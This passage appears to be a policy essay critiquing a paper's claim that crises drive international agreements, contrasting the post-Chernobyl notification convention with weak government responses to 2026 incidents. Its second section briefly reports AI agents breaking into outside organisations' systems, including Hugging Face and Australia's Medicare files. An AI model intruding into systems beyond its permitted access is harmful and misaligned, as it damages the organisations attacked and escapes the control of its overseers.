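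Chernobyl, which the paper mentions only briefly, supports the argument better. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing for two days while radiation drifted across Europe. Within five months, countries meeting at the IAEA adopted a binding convention that requires governments to notify others of such an accident. The agency already existed and could host the negotiations, and the new duty placed little burden on governments.

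### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

A first test came in 2026, when AI agents got into the systems of outside organisations. The cases include the July attack on Hugging Face, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare files and others that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

Legislators in Washington and London called for new laws, but neither Congress nor Parliament had passed one by the start of December. The EU's new powers took effect in August, but the EU had set that date two years earlier. The Trump administration's most forceful binding measure of the autumn was the November chip rule, which restricts a rival's access to compute but does not make American tests safer.

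Two months after the White House accord, the administration met the companies again and set dates for carrying it out. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should also have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee should meet to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord is still voluntary.

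The main international result was the US–China dialogue and its incident channel. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold the talks, before any of these incidents, so the announcement is weaker evidence for the crisis argument than its timing, ten weeks after the attack, seems to suggest. The attack may have persuaded them to add the channel or move faster, though neither government has said so. Unlike the convention after Chernobyl, the announcement created no legal duty to report anything.

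The four conditions help explain why the response stopped there. Officials could treat the July attack as one company's mistake. No international body had the authority to investigate it, and governments had no equivalent of the IAEA at which to negotiate. The damage was also uneven. An American company's agents had attacked an American platform, which gave China less reason to change its policy than if Chinese banks had failed on the same day.

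Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that 2026 had incidents but no crisis, since nobody is known to have died and the damage was far smaller than WannaCry's. That may be right, but their argument then risks fitting every outcome, because any event that doesn't lead to an agreement can be called too small. They could make it testable by stating in advance how much harm, and to which countries, should be enough to produce an agreement. By their own account, even WannaCry, which cost $8 billion and disrupted hospitals, led to almost no international rules.
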